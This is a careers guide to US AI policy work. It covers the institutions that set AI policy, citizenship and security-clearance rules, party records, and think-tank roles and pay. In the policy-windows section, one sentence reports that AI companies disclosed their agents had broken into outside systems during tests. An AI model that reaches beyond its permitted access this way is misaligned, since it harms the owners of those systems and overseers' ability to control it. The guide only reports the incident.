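# Careers in US AI policy through think tanks, government, intelligence and the military

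## Who decides US policy on AI, and which jobs feed those decisions

US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, budgets, regulations, presidential orders and voluntary agreements through which the federal government affects how companies build AI systems, who can buy them and how its own agencies use them. No single regulator covers the field. As of October 2026, Congress had passed no law broadly regulating the development or use of AI, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Decisions come from Congress's routine work on spending and oversight, the White House, departments such as Commerce and the Pentagon, the intelligence services and the armed forces. Advocacy groups and think tanks (organisations that research policy and try to get officials to use the results) compete for the attention of all these institutions.

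Some people who take these jobs want binding safety rules or slower development of the most advanced systems, while others want fewer rules and faster development to help the economy or stay ahead of China. The administration is divided too. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that a new White House task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Career advice on the subject also has a slant. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its account of how the institutions work is just as useful to someone with the opposite aim, but its ranking of employers is less useful to them.

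### Formal and informal power

80,000 Hours distinguishes formal power, meaning legal authority, from informal power, which can't be enforced but can influence the people who hold that authority. Formal power over AI is essentially the authority to allocate money, make laws, set rules and give orders.

Congress appropriates the money that departments spend. In 2024 they spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications and $69 million on national AI research institutes. CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models, gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). The relative amounts are a rough guide to the government's priorities.

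Only Congress can make binding national law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the testing centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until such a bill passes, the centre depends on the support of the executive branch, which has already renamed it twice.

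Agencies write rules that fill in the details of laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of Commerce, decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad and to whom. Command is the president's authority over the agencies and the armed forces. In June 2026, Donald Trump used it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

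Informal power works through advice, agenda-setting and coordination. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is an example of advice. In it, outside experts, including former deputy assistant secretary of defense Michael Horowitz, assessed the June memorandum, but officials are free to ignore their assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, tried to set the agenda by publishing a framework that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the proposal in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group published it while a White House task force was working out the government's dealings with those developers.

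In early December 2026, that task force also agreed dates with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic for a set of safety commitments, including hiring an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

This kind of power can work quickly. Officials got dates from six companies about nine weeks after the companies signed the underlying accord, while AI safety bills were stuck in the Senate. But the pledges give officials no penalty to impose if a company misses its date. Trump has preferred this voluntary approach. In June he signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, according to the White House's *President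 Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### What each institution can and cannot do

Congress sets an annual budget of roughly $6 trillion, writes laws, and questions officials through hearings, letters and subpoenas. It moves slowly and rarely passes stand-alone bills, so members usually attach AI provisions to bills that must pass every year, such as the National Defense Authorization Act. They then depend on the executive branch to carry out those provisions.

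The White House offices, about 2,000 people in more than 20 units, set the president's priorities, prepare executive orders, propose the budget and broker compromises between agencies. In a crisis they can act within hours. They cannot make law or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president can cancel their work by signing a replacement. Trump's June memorandum, for example, replaced Joe Biden's on the same subject.

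Departments and agencies carry out laws and orders. They write regulations, fund and manage about $200 billion of research and development a year, test AI systems and take companies to court. Each of these actions needs a legal basis, which constrains agencies while no general AI law exists. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force has concentrated on what officials can get from companies under current law.

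The intelligence community, 18 organisations coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence, tells policymakers what foreign governments and companies are doing with AI. Trump made that subject a priority for collection and analysis in the White House memorandum. Analysts are not supposed to recommend policies. The intelligence agencies have no general authority to regulate AI developers, but Trump directed them to help willing companies protect their technology.

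The armed forces buy, test and use AI, and they use training and doctrine to set how far commanders may rely on it. They act on civilian orders and cannot set rules for the whole industry, but they have leverage as customers. Trump told the Pentagon to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may keep the ability to switch off a system that troops depend on.

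Think tanks can study a problem for a year, publish model legislation, or brief a congressional aide the day before a hearing, but they have no power to decide policy. A think tank that one party trusts may also have few readers in government once the other party takes over.

### Appointees and career civil servants

Political appointees and career civil servants staff the civilian side of the executive branch. The administration chooses the appointees, who fill most of the senior posts and normally leave with the president, often sooner. Career civil servants are hired on merit, generally through public openings, and stay when the presidency changes hands. 80,000 Hours estimates that appointees make up about a tenth of White House staff, or around 200 appointees to 1,800 career staff. Their share is far smaller in the departments, and career staff hold the vast majority of posts across the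 executive branch, which employs about three million people.

Political appointees and civil servants may do much the same work in a given week, and both have to advance the administration's policies whatever their private views. Appointees are usually closer to the decisions but leave sooner. An appointee may be in the room when the president's advisers set policy on chip exports, then lose the job after the next election. A civil servant who understands export licences will probably still be there to explain them to the new team.

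### What influencing policy means in a job

A person can influence AI policy by proposing, drafting, deciding, implementing or informing. Trump's June memorandum shows how these fit together. The president decided by signing it, and the Pentagon then had to implement it, largely by drafting the new weapons directive. Trump had asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Drafters have to work out questions such as what this means for a drone that loses its radio link halfway to a target, and the secretary then has to approve their answers, so one presidential order leads to a series of smaller decisions. Intelligence analysts inform that work by reporting on foreign autonomous weapons, and outside experts can propose clauses.

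The people who decide policy include those who can block it. A senator, for example, can hold up a bill for a time by objecting to a quick vote. Few people ever have that kind of power, and those who do mostly choose among options that others have written. Jobs that involve drafting those options or informing the people who choose among them therefore matter more than their titles suggest.

Claims of influence are hard to check because many people usually work on a text before anyone signs it, and nobody can rerun the process without one of them. A candidate can much more easily find out which of the five a job lets someone do, and how often, by asking people who have held it.

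### Who held authority in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the official with the broadest responsibility for AI in the executive branch was Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump had named him head of the task force and "AI czar" (an informal title for someone who coordinates an issue for the president) on 4 October. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, had left the czar role in March when he reached the 130-day limit of his temporary appointment, The Daily Signal reported. Sriram Krishnan, who had helped shape the administration's AI plan, announced in June that he would leave to start an outside institution on AI policy, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. As late as 22 September, the favourite for czar was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI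 czar’*.

Clayton's task force was to report to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but Wiles was no longer chief of staff by the time of The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Reporters disagreed about how much she had been in charge of AI policy. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said she was not usually involved in it day to day, whereas The Information later called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the preceding eight months.

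All this is a reason not to choose a job because an office looks powerful. Most White House posts require a security clearance, an official decision that a person may see classified information. Getting one can take from a few months to more than a year, and by then the office may have lost its leader or its responsibilities.

### Policy windows and career capital

A policy window is a short period when events make a policy change feasible that wasn't before. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which vastly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed new meat safety laws in 1906, four months after the publication of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel set in the meatpacking industry.

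September 2026 offered an opportunity to secure voluntary AI safety commitments, but not binding law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* how a researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with a public warning that AI threatened human existence. The resignation went viral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Trump, who had dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month, signed a safety accord with top AI executives on 29 September. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. That month, being able to advise the White House on what an accord should contain was presumably more useful than having a finished bill ready.

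The officials best placed to use the moment were already in their posts. Senior members of the administration had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), published twelve days before the accord. This is the main argument for starting early to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs possible. 80,000 Hours cites COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight, and advises newcomers not to insist on a first job with AI in its title. An intern in Congress will spend much of the day answering phones and won't get to specialise in AI risk, but may learn how an office works and make useful contacts.

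The argument against long preparation is that AI is advancing quickly. Someone who expects the most important decisions within three to five years has little use for a six-year doctorate, and 80,000 Hours recommends that such people choose shorter degrees and jobs that deal with AI sooner. The right amount of preparation therefore depends on when those decisions will come, and people who follow the field closely disagree about that. Career capital can also be lost or tied to one party. Working for a party's politicians, or donating to a candidate, may improve someone's job prospects on that side and harm them on the other, sometimes for years.

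## What to settle first: citizenship, security clearance and party record

Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens, and many that involve AI also require a security clearance. Political appointments usually go to people whose record suits the party in power. An applicant can check all of this before paying for a degree or moving to Washington.

### Which jobs are open to non-citizens

Agencies fill ordinary career jobs, known as the "competitive service", through open competition. A 1976 executive order limits these jobs to citizens and US nationals (mostly people born in American Samoa). Agencies can make rare exceptions when they find no qualified citizen, according to *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply?*, a page from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. A career post at the Commerce Department is therefore closed to nearly all foreigners,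 including permanent residents with green cards.

Congress is a little more open. Its staff are outside the competitive service, so the main limit is a clause in spending law about who may be paid a federal salary. The Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* lists the people who qualify, including citizens, permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, and refugees who have declared that they intend to become citizens. The U.S. House of Representatives and the Senate Employment Office apply much the same list to their paid jobs. Permanent residents no longer count as seeking citizenship if they don't apply within six months of becoming eligible. Most people become eligible five years after getting a green card, or three if they have been married to a citizen throughout that time.

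A green-card holder can legally work on a Senate staff but generally can't work for an executive-branch agency. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that non-citizens have a harder time getting hired even in Congress. The Library of Congress, which houses the research service that briefs members on subjects such as AI, may also hire up to 15 non-citizens when no citizen has the special qualifications for a post, but that is too few places to plan a career around. Permanent residents can enlist in the armed forces, but they can't become officers until they are citizens.

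Think tanks are the most realistic Washington employers for foreigners. They are private, so neither the executive order nor the spending law applies to them, and many, such as Brookings, are open to non-citizens who have permission to work. The exceptions are jobs involving classified research for the government. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation with large Pentagon contracts, requires citizenship for that work but not for all its jobs. Some employers accept foreigners but won't pay for their visas, so it is worth checking each advertisement for visa sponsorship as well as citizenship requirements.

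Foreign students who take a US degree can generally work for a year afterwards in a job related to it, or for three years if the degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. After that, most need an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that ties them to a sponsoring employer. Companies have to compete for a capped number of these each year, but universities and nonprofit research organisations, including some think tanks, are exempt from the cap. In September 2025 Trump added a $100,000 charge for many new H-1B workers coming from abroad, initially set to last 12 months, so applicants overseas should check whether it applies to them. Going from a student visa to citizenship can take more than ten years, and people born in India or China often wait far longer because the government caps green cards by country.

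### Government AI jobs in London and Brussels

Someone facing that wait could work on the same problems for another government. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, much as the US Commerce Department's testing centre does. It can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors visas for them, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants for policy and other non-technical jobs must meet the civil service's stricter nationality requirements, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, permission to stay in the UK indefinitely or EU settled status. An Indian or Canadian policy analyst can therefore apply from abroad, while a Brazilian with no UK status generally can't.

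Vetting is a further obstacle for newcomers. Some roles need only basic checks, but the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest requires ten. In its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical researchers, the AI Security Institute states a strong preference for people eligible for the lowest level, so a researcher who has never lived in Britain can get the job but starts at a disadvantage.

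Most technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At one middle grade, staff get £85,000 to £95,000, made up of a £47,355 base salary and an allowance for technical skills. The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base, or about £13,700, to a pension. Policy staff at the same grade presumably earn much less, since the allowance is for technical work.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. Its staff can demand documents from AI companies, order corrections and impose fines. No general AI law gives US officials these powers. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a working knowledge of another. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (July 2026) announced about 40 contract posts for 2027, subject to the budget, for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Contracts last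 one year and can be extended to a total of six years.

That call closed on 8 September 2026, but the EU's general database for contract staff is always open, and candidates must register there to be eligible. Recruiters search it for good matches and invite some people to a multiple-choice test or an interview, neither of which guarantees an offer.

In 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* estimated that a graduate-level contract agent with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about €4,180 a month. The estimate rose to €4,670 with more than five years' experience, and to €6,170 if that person also had two young children. Staff pay an EU tax but no national income tax. Current pay is probably somewhat higher, though an experienced engineer could still earn much more in London.

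Nationality can matter even among EU citizens. The European Commission (2026) encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no posts for them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that pressure to balance nationalities had slowed recruitment and shrunk the candidate pool.

### How a security clearance works

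The two clearances that matter most for policy jobs are Secret and Top Secret. Officials mark information Secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that needs extra protection, often because it could reveal a source. SCI is not a level above Top Secret. Agencies approve people for it separately, usually on top of a Top Secret clearance, and admit them only to the compartments they need for their work. With rare, limited exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance.

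A person can apply for a security clearance only if an agency or government contractor sponsors them, normally after making a conditional job offer. The applicant pays nothing, but has to fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, which covers ten years of addresses and jobs, and seven years of foreign travel, foreign contacts, drug use and financial trouble. Careless answers cause delays. In early 2026 officials sent back 3.4% of applications at this stage, and each rejection added an average of 12.5 days, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a job site for cleared workers.

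Investigators then check the answers against police, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they normally also interview the applicant and people such as colleagues, neighbours and former spouses. Most investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, though some agencies run their own investigations.

Other officials, called adjudicators, make the decision. They use 13 guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence, in force since June 2017, on subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, drugs, crime and personal conduct. Adjudicators use their judgment rather than a points system, considering how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was at the time and whether it is likely to happen again. If they still have doubts, they are supposed to refuse the clearance, but the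 applicant gets written reasons and can appeal.

Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, add a polygraph test, in which an examiner asks questions while recording the applicant's breathing, pulse and sweating. A counterintelligence polygraph covers spying, sabotage and leaks, while a full-scope one also covers crime, drug use and lies on the SF-86. Most jobs in civilian departments don't require a polygraph.

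Vetting continues after a person starts work. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every few years, but in the early 2020s they moved to continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert security staff to events such as an arrest. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, contractors complain that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project and that there is no deadline for resolving it. People given access to SCI must also, for the rest of their lives, let officials review related writing before it is published.

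A clearance is an asset for later jobs. When people who already have one move within the Pentagon, DCSA approves the transfer in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which tracks the government's vetting reforms.

### Drugs, foreign ties, debt and lies

Federal law bars agencies from giving a clearance to anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including cannabis, even in states that have legalised it. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up moving cannabis to a less restrictive federal category, but drugs in that category are still controlled substances.

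Past cannabis use is often forgivable. In December 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that earlier use was relevant but should not decide a case, and suggested that applicants stop by the time they sign the SF-86. Adjudicators consider how often and how recently an applicant used cannabis, and whether the promise to stop is credible. The guidelines set no waiting period, but individual agencies can. The FBI, for example, adopted a rule in 2021 barring applicants who had used cannabis in the previous year.

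Adjudicators look at foreign ties to judge whether a foreign government could pressure the applicant through a relative, partner or investment. The country matters a great deal, so an applicant with a spouse from Canada is usually easier to clear than one with a spouse from China, particularly if the Chinese spouse has a parent in government. Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself, and long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour.

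Debt is a problem mainly when people don't pay it. A large student loan with regular payments is normal, while $15,000 of ignored credit card bills suggests that someone is careless about obligations or might be tempted by a bribe. Adjudicators are more lenient when the debt came from illness, divorce or a layoff and the person has kept to a repayment plan.

Lying about any of these is usually worse than admitting them. An applicant who smoked cannabis at 22 and conceals it at 25 adds a new lapse to the old one and shows a willingness to deceive the government about security. A foreign intelligence service could also use the secret to blackmail them. Deliberately lying on the form is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Applicants often underestimate how easily the truth can come out, since a former housemate may innocently mention it to an investigator. Someone who forgot to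 list something should correct the form before an investigator raises it, because doing so counts in their favor under the guidelines.

### How long it takes

The published waiting times differ so much because officials measure different parts of the process and different groups of people.

| What officials measured | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases, April to June 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 40 days | 60 days |
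| Whole process, all of government, October to December 2025 (Jones) | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole process, contractors only, all cases, latest average in 2026 (ClearanceJobs) | 197 days | 243 days |

The government-wide figures come from official reports compared in Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*. Officials first put the Secret figure at 104 days and later changed it without explanation. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that the Secret figure also includes a great many military recruits, which makes it a poor guide to civilian cases. For contractors seeking a Top Secret clearance, the investigation took 97 of the 243 days and adjudication took 126. An applicant whose investigation has finished may therefore still have more than half the wait to come.

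None of these numbers is very reliable. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. A third of it was off by more than 20%. GAO has also cited a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had failed to record or report their times accurately. Waits could also get longer, since pending DCSA investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by mid-year.

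Many people can start work before their investigation is finished. Officials can make a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered interim Top Secret clearances with SCI access, lasting up to six months, for incoming White House staff whose vetting was unfinished.

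### Three applicants with the same offer

Suppose an agency offers three US citizens the same job as a foreign-policy analyst on 11 January 2027 and starts vetting them that day. The job requires a Top Secret clearance and eligibility for Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), as does a post advertised on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. If vetting takes the government-wide average of 205 days, a final decision would come around 4 August. The dates that follow are rough estimates based on that average.

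The applicant with no foreign ties and a clean record could start in late February if the agency allows a start before the final decision and meets the government's 45-day target for most such cases. That target doesn't become binding until the end of the 2028 fiscal year. If the job involves SCI from the first day, the agency may prefer to wait for the final decision, so it is safer to plan for August. With a contractor, the 243-day average would put the start in mid-September.

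The applicant with a foreign spouse is less likely to get a preliminary start, because the form will raise questions that quick checks can't answer. If the spouse comes from a close ally and has no links to its government, August is still plausible. If the spouse's parents live in China, investigators will have more to examine and will find it harder to verify. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) suggests that many Top Secret applicants should expect six months to a year, or longer, once complex cases and polygraph backlogs are included. If the adjudicators approve the case, that would mean a start between July 2027 and January 2028, or later.

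The third applicant last used cannabis on 10 October 2026, three months before the offer, and admits it. An agency with no fixed waiting period might still clear an occasional user who has stopped, and clearance would probably come between August and the end of 2027. An agency that requires a year without cannabis would withdraw the offer. The applicant could reapply in October 2027 and, if the process took the same average time, start in early May 2028.

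None of the three should quit their job or sign a lease in Washington until the agency confirms a start date in writing. They should also have enough work or savings to last well beyond August.

### How a party record opens and closes jobs

Congressional offices openly consider applicants' politics. They often want people who share the member's political and ideological interests, according to the Senate Employment Office's *Senate office opportunities*. Some also prefer applicants who have lived, studied or worked in the senator's state, especially for junior posts. Six months on a Republican's campaign in Ohio could be an applicant's best qualification for a job with an Ohio Republican, but could also lead a Democratic office to reject them.

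Presidents also choose appointees partly for loyalty, and 80,000 Hours warns that a donation to one party may keep someone from being appointed while the other holds the White House. A past job at a think tank associated with one side can have the same effect.

Donations are easy to find. The Federal Election Commission publishes the name and employer of anyone who gives a federal candidate more than $200 in an election cycle. Smaller donations also appear if they go through ActBlue or WinRed, the main Democratic and Republican fundraising platforms, so $25 given as a student can come up in a job interview ten years later.

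Trump's administration has looked at these records closely. *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (Los Angeles Times, January 2025) reported that an application form on the transition website asked people how they had supported Trump in 2024, with fundraising and knocking on doors among the choices. *Trump tests job candidates asking who won 2020 election* (Fortune, March 2025) reported that background checks before an offer included a review of political donations and online activity. A White House spokesperson defended the screening, arguing that any private employer would want staff who supported its mission. Earlier presidents also gave jobs to campaign aides and donors. People who pass the vetting can still lose their posts, as a director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre did.

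The reports about career staff are more unusual, because federal law bars agencies from choosing them by political affiliation. Sentinel Colorado, citing a single anonymous source familiar with the matter, reported that officials on loan to the National Security Council, many of them career staff, would face questions about their votes, donations and social media posts.

The evidence about job applications is much better. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management introduced a hiring plan with four essay questions for jobs at grade GS-5 and above on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. One question was how applicants would advance the president's executive orders and priorities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. Three unions sued that November, calling the question a loyalty test. Scott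 Kupor, the agency's director, replied in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring* that the essays were optional and that managers could not consider political beliefs. The unions later told the court that applicants could not skip the question, Government Executive (2026) reported. The question had appeared in about 5,800 job postings when they sued and in more than 70,000 by September 2026.

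On 11 September 2026 a federal judge in Boston, George O'Toole, blocked agencies from asking the question while the case continues. According to AFSCME (2026), one of the unions that sued, he thought the unions were likely to succeed in arguing that the question violated applicants' right to free speech. But he found that he could not stop managers from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications*). Interviewers may still ask people who applied before the ruling about their answers, so it is worth keeping a copy.

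Someone who hasn't chosen a party can keep more jobs open by not donating or campaigning for now, and by starting at a think tank that both parties use or in a career government job. But anyone who wants to work for a senator or become a political appointee will eventually have to show some commitment to a party, and rivals who volunteered on a campaign at 21 will already have people to vouch for them.

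## Working at a Washington think tank

Think tanks are the easiest of these employers to join without citizenship, a security clearance or a party record. Washington has more than a hundred of them. Researchers typically stay a few years, move into government, and sometimes return when their party loses the White House. The work depends largely on who funds the research and who reads it.

### Who pays and who listens

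RAND is a contract researcher, so its clients mostly choose the questions. It reports that it had about 2,025 staff in 2025, and its *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for that fiscal year. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of the money, and more than half of the total came from defence, homeland security and other national security agencies. Most of the research is public, but some is classified.

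RAND runs four federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are private bodies that do research for the government under long-term contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), such centres exist to give agencies research capabilities that neither the government nor private companies can provide effectively alone. Three of RAND's centres serve the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the fourth serves clients including the Pentagon's leadership, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defence intelligence agencies.

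Federal money covered 98.4% of FFRDCs' research spending in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, a survey by NCSES, the government's science statistics agency. Their researchers often see data that outsiders can't, but a study's most important reader may be one office in the Pentagon. MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University also run FFRDCs. They employ many engineers, so someone who would rather test military AI systems than write about them may be happier there than at a typical think tank.

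RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) works differently from the rest of RAND. Its researchers choose many of their own projects and donors pay for them, according to RAND, so a newcomer could presumably go years without working on a Pentagon contract. CAST's researchers study subjects such as the security of AI data centres, the electricity AI needs, and ways to check whether countries comply with an international agreement on AI. The center grew to about 75 full-time staff in less than three years, according to the RAND job advertisement *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*.

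The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. It started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and has 51 to 100 employees, according to 80,000 Hours' *Georgetown University, Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It produces nonpartisan, data-heavy research for national security officials and congressional staff.

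The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are closer to the defence establishment. They take money from foundations, companies and governments, and many of their readers work at the Pentagon or for the committees that oversee it. CSIS has dozens of programmes, including several separate teams on China, and their funding and culture can differ a great deal, so applicants should research the programme as carefully as the institute.

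Party-aligned institutes write mainly for one party, as the Heritage Foundation does for Republicans and the Center for American Progress does for Democrats. At least 66 Heritage employees and alumni had joined Trump's first administration by January 2018. These institutes are a good choice for someone already committed to one party.

Several smaller groups focus on AI or new technology more broadly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works on national security, computing power and international strategy. The Institute for Progress also covers immigration and science funding. The Foundation for American Innovation has close ties to the political right. Its *Job Listing* (2025) describes its politics as those of "builders, hackers, and founders".

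The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) dates from 2016 but had no permanent staff in Washington until recently. In November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office there and said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens in the coming years. By then it had trained 30 people in two rounds of a three-month fellowship and three groups of working professionals on a part-time course. The course takes people from Congress, the executive branch and other think tanks, so it probably helps GovAI's researchers find readers for their work. At such a small office, a junior researcher may brief a Senate aide sooner than at RAND, but has fewer colleagues to learn from.

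### From research assistant to senior fellow

Research assistants do whatever a senior researcher needs. CNAS's *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program* advertised a three-year post supporting one fellow who studies AI risks, combining research, writing and administration. The defence team's equivalent, *Research Assistants/Associate, Defense Program*, required a bachelor's degree and US citizenship. In autumn 2026 CSET also had part-time openings for current Georgetown master's students. CSET said one of these involved sorting more than 14,000 pieces of space debris by type and owner.

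The next step up is research analyst. At CSET, analysts review literature, build datasets, interview experts, co-write papers and summarise Washington events for colleagues. CSET's *Research Analysts* asked for experience with spreadsheets and familiarity with a statistical tool such as Python or R.

An associate fellow runs projects. CNAS's *Associate Fellow* required a master's degree for a three-year post on AI security. The duties included designing research, writing op-eds, organising workshops and meeting members of Congress. They also included researching potential funders, writing grant applications and reporting to donors, which can surprise people who expect to spend their time on research.

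Fellows lead work on a subject, manage junior staff, brief officials and talk to journalists. Senior fellows do the same with more experience and better contacts. In 2026 CSET was looking for someone at either level to lead a new team working on the most advanced AI systems. CNAS's *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* listed a three-year post with a salary of $100,000 to $185,000.

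Job titles mean different things at different think tanks. The Center for Global Development's *Policy Fellow*, a post on AI in poorer countries, required at least 12 years of policy experience, four times what CSET wanted from a research fellow. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* did work much like a fellow's, but without "fellow" in the title. CSET's *Director of Analysis*, a senior post, involved managing more than 25 researchers.

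| Post | Advertised pay | Minimum qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Research analyst, CSET | $72,000–80,000 | Bachelor's degree and 2 years' experience |
| Research fellow, CSET | $100,000–130,000 | Graduate degree and 3 years |
| AI policy resident (associate), RAND | $110,900–152,500 | Doctorate; or master's and 3 years; or bachelor's and 5 years |
| AI policy resident (specialist), RAND | $126,400–183,300 | Doctorate and 3 years; or master's and 6 years; or bachelor's and 8 years |
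| Policy fellow, Center for Global Development | $130,000–150,000 | Graduate degree and 12 years |
| Senior fellow, CSET | $160,000–190,000 | Graduate degree, and 5 years in senior public service or 10 years in the private sector |
| Director of analysis, CSET (2025) | $210,000–235,000 | Graduate degree or equivalent, and 10 years |

All rows but the last date from 2026. RAND's terms are unusually good for people without a graduate degree, since someone with a bachelor's and five years of relevant experience can start at $110,900. Some employers that mention a degree are flexible about it. For a *Research Fellow* post on military uses of AI, CSET accepted five years of professional experience instead. For foreigners, visa rules may matter more than pay. The Center for Global Development will sponsor a US work visa, but CSET won't. RAND preferred candidates who could get a security clearance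 but didn't require it.

At most think tanks, researchers are a minority of the staff. The rest work in communications, events, fundraising and operations, and these jobs can also lead to a policy career. In October 2026, CSET was offering a junior recruiter $35 an hour.

Junior research jobs may change soon. CAST has a project to develop AI analysts that can do its research "at machine speed and scale". If that works, the easiest tasks to hand over will probably be literature reviews and data cleaning, which now fill much of an assistant's week. Applicants therefore have reason to ask at an interview how much contact the job offers with officials and their staff.

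### How a finding becomes advice

Suppose an analyst discovers from company filings that Chinese firms are renting banned AI chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, and writes a 40-page report with every source footnoted. The official who could close this loophole almost certainly won't read the whole report, though journalists and other researchers may.

That official might read a short memo. Todd Moss, a former State Department official who runs an energy think tank, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government* that most of his policy work consists of private one- or two-page memos, each written to get a particular person to do a particular thing. Moss used to fill his papers with statistical tables, but in government he never saw one. His staff gave him summaries of a page or less. A memo on the rented chips would have to explain which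 existing law lets the Commerce Department act, what the department should change and which companies will complain.

A briefing gives officials and aides the chance to object. Moss and a colleague proposed a new government agency to finance projects in poorer countries. When they first met with Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, he stood up and called the idea terrible. They came back with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation his aide was suggesting improvements. The proposal changed a good deal before it became the US International Development Finance Corporation. Pentagon staff have been harder to brief since July 2025, when the department restricted their attendance at think tank events.

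If a committee takes up the issue, its staff may invite the analyst's boss to testify. The witness submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and answers questions. Testimony puts the evidence on the public record and gives members something to quote. But staff usually know roughly what a witness will say before they send the invitation, so testimony is often a sign that someone in Congress was already persuaded.

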